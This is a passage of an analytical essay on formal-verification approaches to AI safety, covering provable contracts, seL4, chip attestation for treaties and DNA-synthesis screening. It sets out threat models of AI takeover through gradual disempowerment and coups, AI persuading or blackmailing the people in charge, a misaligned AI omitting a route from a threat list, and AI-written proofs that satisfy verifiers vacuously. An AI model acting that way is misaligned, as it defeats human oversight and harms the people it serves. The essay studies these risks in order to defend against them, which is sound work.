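| Spread the virus with AI-controlled drones | Drones fly only with a proof of safety |
| Spread their message afterwards with social media bots | Accounts need proof that they belong to a human |

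The barrier against bots is the only one that would come too late to stop the virus. Several barriers in a row can give strong protection even if each is imperfect. If the barriers on design, synthesis and drones each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But the failures might not be independent. If all three barriers relied on the same type of secure chip, one flaw in the chip could defeat them all.

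Some barriers also matter more than others. Terrorists can release a virus without a drone, and a skilled biologist might design the virus without an AI. Making the DNA is closer to a necessary step, although terrorists could still steal a natural virus from a laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore begin by guarding nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. They would then guard the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Controlling the chips would also let governments slow AI development.

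The barriers would be "provable contracts", which are formal rules that a device's secure hardware checks before the device acts. If its sensors detect tampering, the hardware can delete the cryptographic keys that the device needs. A provable contract is supposed to make a violation physically impossible, rather than deter people with the threat of a court case as a legal contract does. In a 2023 talk, Tegmark argued that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary, or against a person who uses a superintelligence, and that the harm must be made impossible.

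Tegmark and Omohundro support this with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right in principle for a machine with a finite number of states. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the machine has a flaw.

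In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. He doubts, for instance, that anyone can prove how synthesis machines and drones will behave in the real world. Even if engineers overcome that problem, guarding these machines would not prevent a catastrophe that doesn't require them.

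### A narrower defence

Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal for guaranteed safe AI, defended a more limited version in 2025, which she doesn't claim would deal with every risk from AI. She thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe to say. It also doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences between people average out.

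An electricity grid shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose that each of a million households has a 30 percent chance of using its oven at six o'clock, independently of the others. The grid operator should expect 300,000 ovens, with a typical error of only

√(1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 458,

or about 0.15 percent. The operator can be nearly certain about the total without knowing anything about a particular household. The calculation fails if the households all react to the same thing, such as a televised appeal to cook early. An AI that persuades millions of people at once would undermine predictions of their behaviour in the same way.

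Ammann has in mind AI systems that are too capable for present tests to make safe, but not capable enough to discover new physical principles by computation alone. Talking to such a system might be unsafe because it could exploit people's psychology, so they would keep it behind a checker. If a problem has exactly one solution and the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline. It therefore controls a single bit, like the oracle that only proves theorems. Engineers could write a grid problem this way if they included a rule for breaking ties, but there is no uniquely correct memo on foreign policy.

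Checking a short period at a time makes the proof easier, because nobody has to prove that the AI's plan is safe for a whole year. A program might confirm every few seconds that the AI's next two actions will leave the grid in a state from which a simple backup controller could restore normal operation. If they won't, the backup takes over immediately. The program still relies on an accurate model of the grid.

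Ammann expects such guards to gain time. If engineers secured the software behind power, water and communications, a hostile person or AI would find it harder to cause chaos, and governments would have a better chance of dealing with the problems that guards can't solve. Each application would be narrow, but engineers could produce many with the same tools.

She also thinks guarantees could help rivals cooperate. Two countries might agree to limit how much computing power each uses to train an AI. Each could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to demonstrate that its declared computers had stayed within the limit and still keep its research secret. The proof would not cover undeclared computers, and neither government could use it to decide whether to sign. But it might make possible an agreement that neither would otherwise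 trust. This answers the sceptic more directly than a safer power grid does, because certification would help people carry out a strategic decision that they could not certify.

### Catastrophe without a forbidden step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that has no decisive step. Ammann co-wrote it, so at least one leading defender of guarantees accepts that guarantees cannot cover some risks.

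Their argument starts from why economies and governments serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but economies and governments also need their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A government that depends on taxes from its workers has a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

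If AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, this dependence disappears. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People might live comfortably for a while without much influence over what the economy produces. Later they might no longer be able to afford land, energy or food, and by then they would have no means of regaining control.

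Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could happen while every AI follows the specification it received. A guard could examine every purchase, dismissal and tax payment and find nothing wrong. Suppose that AI takes over 5 percent of the remaining paid human work each year. After 50 years, the share left to people is

0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percent, although no single year brought a dramatic change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds no single agent and no single defining event on this route. It concludes that much of the protection has to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

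Every version of this route includes a step that could be guarded, the point at which AI systems control most of the economy, and a law could state the permitted share exactly. But there is no machine on which to install the guard, so governments would have to enforce the limit through taxes, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and rules that keep people in charge of important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures like these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces wealth, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries without the limit may become the most powerful.

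In a discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Omohundro suggested that secure hardware could address this kind of competition by binding several parties at once. For example, two companies might each earn 10 if both keep human managers and 6 if neither does. If only one replaces its managers, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Each company earns more by replacing its managers, whatever the other does, so both replace them and earn 6. A contract that makes replacement impossible for both would let each earn 10.

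This works if the companies want such a contract and can define what it protects. They may prefer to replace their managers and share the gains, especially if other people bear the losses. A program can confirm that a human approved each decision, but not that the human understood it. A new competitor could also stay outside the contract. Omohundro suggests formalizing other social mechanisms too, such as quadratic voting, in which a voter spends *n*² credits to cast *n* votes on one question. A program could guarantee a correct count, but the voters could still choose to hand control to AI.

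Gradual disempowerment may never happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios share the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt it, but these events would be a matter of luck, so nobody can count on them as a guard.

### Valid orders and lawful messages

A small group could use AI to seize power with orders that every guard accepts. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would weaken this restraint. If a president sends drones to arrest the opposition, the order may have a valid signature and keep the drones within permitted airspace. Engineers could add a rule against unlawful arrests, but a program can't settle whether an emergency decree is constitutional if judges disagree.

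Guards could even make such a coup easier. A soldier can disobey an order that is technically valid but plainly wrong, whereas a machine that cannot break its rules may be unable to refuse an order that complies with them. Whoever writes the rules could then have more reliable control than any earlier ruler had.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this danger. They warn that an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail a small group in charge of something dangerous. They also write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build a superintelligence captures its national government. They propose rules for changing the rules, such as a precisely defined voting procedure, so that no one person can alter a contract.

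Dividing control can help a great deal. Suppose an action requires three people's keys, and each person has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. A program can easily verify the three keys. But if the president appointed all three people and can dismiss them, they may well give in together, and the chance could be close to 20 percent. Keeping them independent is a task for courts, legislatures and the press.

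Mass persuasion can also consist entirely of permitted actions. A campaign to abolish elections might never send an illegal message, and in experiments, AI has already changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did. Tegmark and Omohundro's barrier against this is proof of humanness, also known as proof of personhood. This is usually a credential showing that a real person holds an account, ideally without revealing who. If each person can get only one credential, nobody can create 10,000 accounts to pose as that many worried citizens.

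Such a credential shows who holds an account but not who writes its messages. In a country with 50 million users, a campaign that rented the credentials of one user in a thousand would have 50,000 accounts that looked human. People can also post text that an AI wrote for them, and many ask chatbots for advice knowing that they are machines. Proof of personhood would therefore make one kind of deception more expensive without limiting how persuasive an AI can be. Persuasion could also defeat the guards on other steps. If a biosafety board decides which DNA sequences a machine may produce, an attacker could persuade the board to approve a dangerous one.

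### How much risk would remain

In a hypothetical example, three routes carry all the risk of catastrophe. Guards stop most attacks on two of them, and the third is unguarded.

| Route | Share of the original risk | Proportion that guards stop | Remaining share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks on infrastructure | 40% | 95% | 2% |
| Engineered viruses | 35% | 80% | 7% |
| Permitted channels, such as gradual disempowerment, coups and mass persuasion | 25% | 0% | 25% |
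| Total | 100% | | 34% |

The guards remove about two thirds of the risk, which would be a major achievement for any safety measure. Of the 34 percentage points that remain, 25 come from permitted channels. Making the other guards perfect would remove only 9 more points. A reform that prevented 40 percent of the catastrophes through permitted channels would remove 10, even if nobody could prove that it worked.

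The calculation also assumes that attackers give up when a guard stops them. Suppose instead that the attackers behind half of the 66 percentage points of risk that the guards remove switch to a permitted channel and succeed just as often. The remaining risk is then 34 + 33 = 67 percent of the original. Not all attackers would switch. A group that wants power may try a coup if it can't threaten a city with a virus, but a terrorist who only wants to kill people may have no use for a lawful campaign.

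The result depends mostly on the share of the risk that comes through permitted channels, which nobody knows. If that share is 5 percent and the other two routes keep their relative sizes, the guards leave 16 percent of the risk; if it is 50 percent, they leave 56 percent. Informed guesses can be high. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. That is one person's estimate, but the argument for guards shouldn't depend on such routes being negligible.

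### The decisions behind the guards

Someone has to choose the guards, write their rules and get them adopted. These are decisions about strategy and institutions, which the sceptics say nobody can certify. If the sceptics are right, the reply may seem to assume a solution to the problem it was supposed to avoid.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that people who base a proof on a world model have "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked directly on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. People who want to install guards also have to do this work, since they need a list of threats before they can choose a cut.

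No proof can show that the list of necessary steps is complete. A graph of routes to catastrophe is a small world in Savage's sense, so an attacker may find a path that nobody drew. The list also needs revising when new technology creates new routes. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the terms of their contracts require "enormous work" in social design. They count the design of provably compliant governance among the unsolved problems and hope mechanism design will help.

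Incomplete adoption is a further difficulty because attackers can look for unguarded machines. Suppose that 950 of the world's 1,000 machines of some dangerous type have a guard. If accidents would otherwise be equally likely on every machine, and the guards always work, they will prevent 95 percent of accidents. But an attacker needs only one of the 50 unguarded machines, so the guards may do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

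Even a perfect proof can therefore leave a great deal of doubt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that the list of routes is complete. If it is, there is a 90 percent chance that the rules are right, and if they are, a 70 percent chance that everyone who matters adopts them. The chance that all the routes are closed is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50,

although every certificate is valid. The other half isn't a total loss, because guards on an incomplete cut still block some attacks.

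The objection doesn't defeat the reply, because the guards can protect people without anyone first certifying these decisions. Railway signals prevent collisions whether or not anyone has proved that the law requiring them was wise. Choosing the guards is also easier in some ways than judging every piece of strategic advice from an AI. A government can take years over the choice, publish its reasons, invite critics to look for gaps and correct the rules after a near miss. One good choice then protects against many later plans that use a guarded step, including plans nobody imagined.

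The objection limits the reply, because the guards can be no better than the uncertified judgement behind them. It also supports the claim that strategy and institutional design have unusual leverage, since a few decisions about what to guard affect everything the guards later do.

This limit is most serious if governments ask AI systems to make those decisions. An AI with bad aims could leave one route off the list, and that route could stay open even if every guard on the list worked perfectly. Independent teams of people and different AI systems could search for missing routes, which would help unless they all overlooked the same one.

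## How far software, chips and DNA synthesis can be specified

Proponents of guarantees most often want to guard software, the chips that train AI systems, and the machines that make DNA. In each case someone has to state exactly what the guard must prevent. Computer scientists can do this well for some software. For chips, they can state how much computation a company may use, but not which uses are dangerous. Proponents and critics disagree about whether biologists know enough to state anything useful for DNA.

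### What the proofs about seL4 cover

The most basic security property of a computer is that nobody gets in without permission. *Provably safe systems* calls this quite easy to specify formally. One version would be:

For every user *u* and time *t*, if *u*'s account is open at time *t*, then someone entered *u*'s password at or before *t*.

A program either has this property or doesn't, because every term refers to something inside the computer. But a thief who tricks *u* into revealing the password also satisfies the condition.

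Proofs about a whole computer usually start with the kernel, the program that controls memory and what every other program may do. seL4 is a small kernel with one of the best-known proofs in the field. As *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains, its developers proved that all of its C code meets a formal specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. They also proved security properties. According to Ammann's call for cybersecurity proposals, the work took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

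DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether such effort makes real machines safer. In the 2010s, its HACMS project put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles and had a red team of friendly attackers try to break in. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack, even in a manned helicopter. This is better evidence than a proof alone because the attackers could look for anything the proof had left out, but it covers only a few vehicles and one set of attackers.

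### Where verified systems fail

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run on several computers in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The bugs came from assumptions that the proofs relied on, and they found none in the verified protocols themselves.

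*Formal Verification is Overrated* gives a useful way to sort such failures. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, distinguishes between the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality. A proof connects the specification to the program, but it leaves gaps between the properties and the specification and between the program and reality.

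Andrew Dickson illustrates the second of these gaps with the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers formally checked the software that helped it land in 2021, but they had no proof about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software might have reduced the failure rate to

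0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 40 percent.

Ammann's call for proposals estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cybercrime comes from attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer. The rest involves methods such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, or tampering with a supplier's products. Verified software would do little against either. A proof about source code also doesn't cover the compiler that translates it or the chip that runs it. Manufacturers typically describe a chip's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, and people may notice the ambiguities only when two chips behave differently.

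### Systems that have no specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that for most software, nobody could write a complete specification. Galois is an American company that verifies software for governments and businesses. The company imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless they receive a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Galois thinks humanity could do this for less than the $2.2–2.4 billion cost of a series of Marvel films, because people already know what a compiler must do. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, humanity would fail, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

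According to Galois, a useful specification is usually mathematically clean and easy to reason about. It describes a clear boundary between the system and everything outside, its users broadly agree on it, and it changes little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels such as seL4 have specifications like this, but Galois considers these systems a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

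Galois's best evidence is the PDF format, which has an official standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years trying to formalize it for DARPA. Many real PDF files break the standard, and because users blame the reader when a file won't open, readers repair these files, each slightly differently. In a large collection, Galois could not classify most of the files as either good or bad. Its final specification matched neither what existing readers do nor what they should do. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, and then lack clear specifications for other software.

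This is one company's experience, but Galois has a long record and a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. The argument is mainly about complete specifications, though, and a program can be confined without one. Suppose a hospital opens email attachments in an unverified PDF reader, and a verified kernel lets the reader do nothing except read that one file and draw on the screen. Nobody has to define a PDF to prove that the reader cannot send patient records to a stranger. A malicious file could still make the reader display the wrong dose of a drug. Browsers are harder to confine, because people use them to send passwords and payments over the internet.

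Guards of this kind are becoming more urgent. According to Ammann's call for proposals, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. A later model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

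### AI that writes its own proofs

Tegmark reported in late 2025 that AI models had written verified programs for 44 percent of tasks in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a task counted as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The rates therefore overstate how well individual models performed. The best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9 percent of the tasks in Rust and 17.9 percent in Lean.

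Progress since then has been fast on some tests. In DafnyBench, an AI must fill in the missing parts of proofs for 782 programs, given their specifications. The best model solved 68 percent when the test came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7 percent for a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*AxDafny* also tried harder problems, for which the AI had to write the program as well as the proof. The AI produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. The researchers then translated these solutions into Python and ran the problems' ordinary tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory. The tests caught no wrong answers. The translation may account for some of the slowness, but a user who needs an answer within two seconds still has to include that limit in the specification.

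An AI can also prove something that hardly matters. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes. For the list 5, 3, 7 it returns 0 instead of 7, but the proof is still valid.

Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, on a standard set of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of its 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent didn't state what the result must be, so the verifier had mainly confirmed that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9 percent had a proof that referred to a separate specification. The researchers stress that this isn't a defect of the system, which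 wasn't told to state the required result. A program that doesn't refer to a separate specification may still contain a meaningful one of its own. But anyone who saw only the 99.1 percent figure would think far more had been proved.

One verification system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, many of them probably because the specification did not capture the task.

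People are also using AI to verify whole systems. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described language models that failed to prove a theorem from seL4, often because they cited lemmas that don't exist. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole lemma and no prescribed method, outperformed systems built specifically for writing proofs.

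*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes an even larger effort. Many AI agents work in parallel on verifying xv6, a small operating system, down to the level of the processor. Their proofs run to 1.6 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but no one has to read them because a trusted checker verifies them. People don't fully trust most of the specifications for individual functions, but if an agent gets one wrong in a way that conflicts with the rest of the kernel, the checker rejects the final theorem. People still need to examine that theorem and the axioms it rests on.

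Agents reduce the labor of verification more than they expand what can be verified. An agent can write a thousand intermediate specifications for a kernel because the final theorem tests them, but nobody has such a theorem for a browser.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards systems that people can specify. It originally aimed to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could be useful in business and industry, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. By May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international consensus was less likely. The programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI, because ordinary models were improving so quickly, and spent the money on tools for modelling and proof.

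It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, though existing projects continued. According to Ammann's programme page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that has to go through it. If attackers can get a powerful model elsewhere, it makes more sense to strengthen what they would attack.

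By October 2026 the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals describes eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Ammann wanted a red team because the specification may be incomplete and the list of threats may omit a real one. Fonseca and colleagues found problems much like these.

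The first projects were not due to start until September 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027, so it may not show much about harder fields. It still includes work relevant to those fields. In August, 15 of the 22 theory projects on Ammann's list were still active. The theory projects aim to create mathematical languages for describing many kinds of system, including sound overapproximations of those systems.

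### What a chip could prove about a training run

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips for months at a time. A chip can provide evidence about what it did through attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading.
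3. It signs the fingerprint with its key.
4. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

The approved program can then keep a log of the training run, including the number of operations. For a typical language model, this number is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion fragments needs about

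6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

If a treaty allows at most 10<sup>25</sup>, the run complies. "Used at most 10<sup>25</sup> operations" is completely formal.

To enforce the limit, inspectors would also need to know that the log is complete. Suppose the data centre has 10,000 chips that each normally perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The declared run accounts for 60 percent of that, so the owner has to declare other work or show that the chips were idle. Power meters could help confirm the owner's account.

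*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods like these for agreements between rival states. It proposes six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
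| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, compared with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
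| Intelligence agencies | Spying and intercepted communications | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

Some versions of the chip features are already common, because companies use them for cybersecurity. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until much more research is done. The layers based on people need less preparation. Baker and colleagues base their conclusions on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices.

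A state that wanted to cheat would look for the method that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing a false log but only a 40 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, the state would build the data centre, and the effective chance of detection would be 40 percent.

Dickson raises a related problem for any guarantee about a physical machine. Even if a proof is valid, an inspector has to establish that the actual machine matches the one the proof describes and has no hidden defect or back door. He concludes that such proofs would require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Baker and colleagues largely agree that this is difficult, and they list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open problem.

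### Amount of computation and purpose

A rule for chips has to refer to something measurable, such as the amount of computation, the training data, or the model's score on a test, because no log can show that a training run "was not used for a dangerous purpose". The same model may help one biologist design a vaccine and another design a virus, and the chips perform the same kinds of operations for both.

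Each of these measures is a substitute for the original concern. Baker and colleagues say that even if inspectors can verify that a model used fewer than a given number of operations or scored below a limit on a risk test, whether the rule addresses that concern is a separate and unsolved problem. For example, if researchers discover a training method that needs only a third of the computation, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations will become weaker, because it will permit a model that used to need 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, even though every certificate remains valid.

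Their methods also cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A few people could run a finished model on far fewer chips, and Baker and colleagues note that a powerful model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. A limit on computation may still be worthwhile because it would restrict who can create the most powerful models and give governments time to respond.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

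Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to work only if given a proof that the product is safe. Dickson replied that nobody can construct such a proof. In his view, the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. He describes a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

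In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection based on the limits of current biology. He says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. More computing power would not help with a process that nobody has discovered.

One reader objected that Dickson had attacked the most ambitious version of the proposal. Proponents had also suggested machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a property that is much easier to specify. "This order does not closely match any entry on the list" is formal once someone has fixed the list and defined a close match, but the guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the list.

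Ammann proposed a way to cover unknown viruses without simulating a body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, so a program would check whether any protein that the DNA codes for could help it do that. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. This is a sound overapproximation, because it treats everything that might enter a cell as dangerous. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

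To reduce this drawback, Ammann would have scientists prepare antibodies against the possible threats the check identifies, and machines would block only the DNA for which no antibody could be found. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring system would have to detect an outbreak. Ammann says all this is too hard for current technology and offers it partly as an illustration.

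Her proposal answers Dickson's main point, because the program needs to model only a small region around the surface of a cell. It answers Hatfield-Dodds less well, because the approximation is sound only if the program never misses a protein that helps a virus enter the cell, and biologists would have to know enough about those interactions to be sure. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the paper on guaranteed safe AI was drafted and had declined to be a co-author. He replied that he did not believe anyone could build models that were both sound and restrictive enough to be useful. The specification is also narrower than "safe", since a disease that destroyed a country's rice harvest could kill many people without infecting any of them.

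### Missed hazards and blocked research

A strict filter misses fewer hazards but blocks more legitimate work. Suppose that laboratories place a million orders a year and five are dangerous. A filter based on a list misses one of the five and blocks 1,000 harmless orders. A sound filter misses none but blocks 50,000. The sound filter therefore blocks

50,000 − 1,000 = 49,000

more harmless orders to stop one more dangerous one. It is the better choice if a missed hazard does more than 49,000 times as much harm as a blocked order. That is easily true if the hazard could start a pandemic, but not if it would at worst make one person ill. A program can apply either filter exactly, but it cannot settle how to weigh a possible pandemic against delayed treatments.

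Governments could make the choice less stark by letting approved laboratories order DNA that the filter would otherwise block. Safety would then depend largely on how well officials choose the laboratories.

The screening companies do is much closer to the list than to Ammann's proposal. They typically compare an order with a database of known hazards, have a specialist look at any match, and check who the customer is. Under the US government's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal funding were to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. None of this proves that a product is safe, and formal guarantees for DNA have not become a priority even for their supporters. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 lists many possible applications, including the monitoring of bioreactors but not DNA synthesis.

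### The three chokepoints compared

| Chokepoint | Property people want | Formal part | Informal remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Nobody takes control of a computer without permission | The code obeys a stated access rule, if the hardware behaves as modelled | Whether the rule covers every threat, and attacks through people, suppliers or unverified code |
| Chips | Nobody creates or uses a dangerous AI system | A declared training run used approved software and at most a stated number of operations | What counts as dangerous, whether the limit still fits the risk, and whether undeclared chips exist |
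| DNA synthesis | No product harms people | An order matches nothing on a fixed list or, in a model of cell entry, codes for nothing that could enter a human cell | Whether the list or the model is complete, other kinds of harm, and how much useful research to block |
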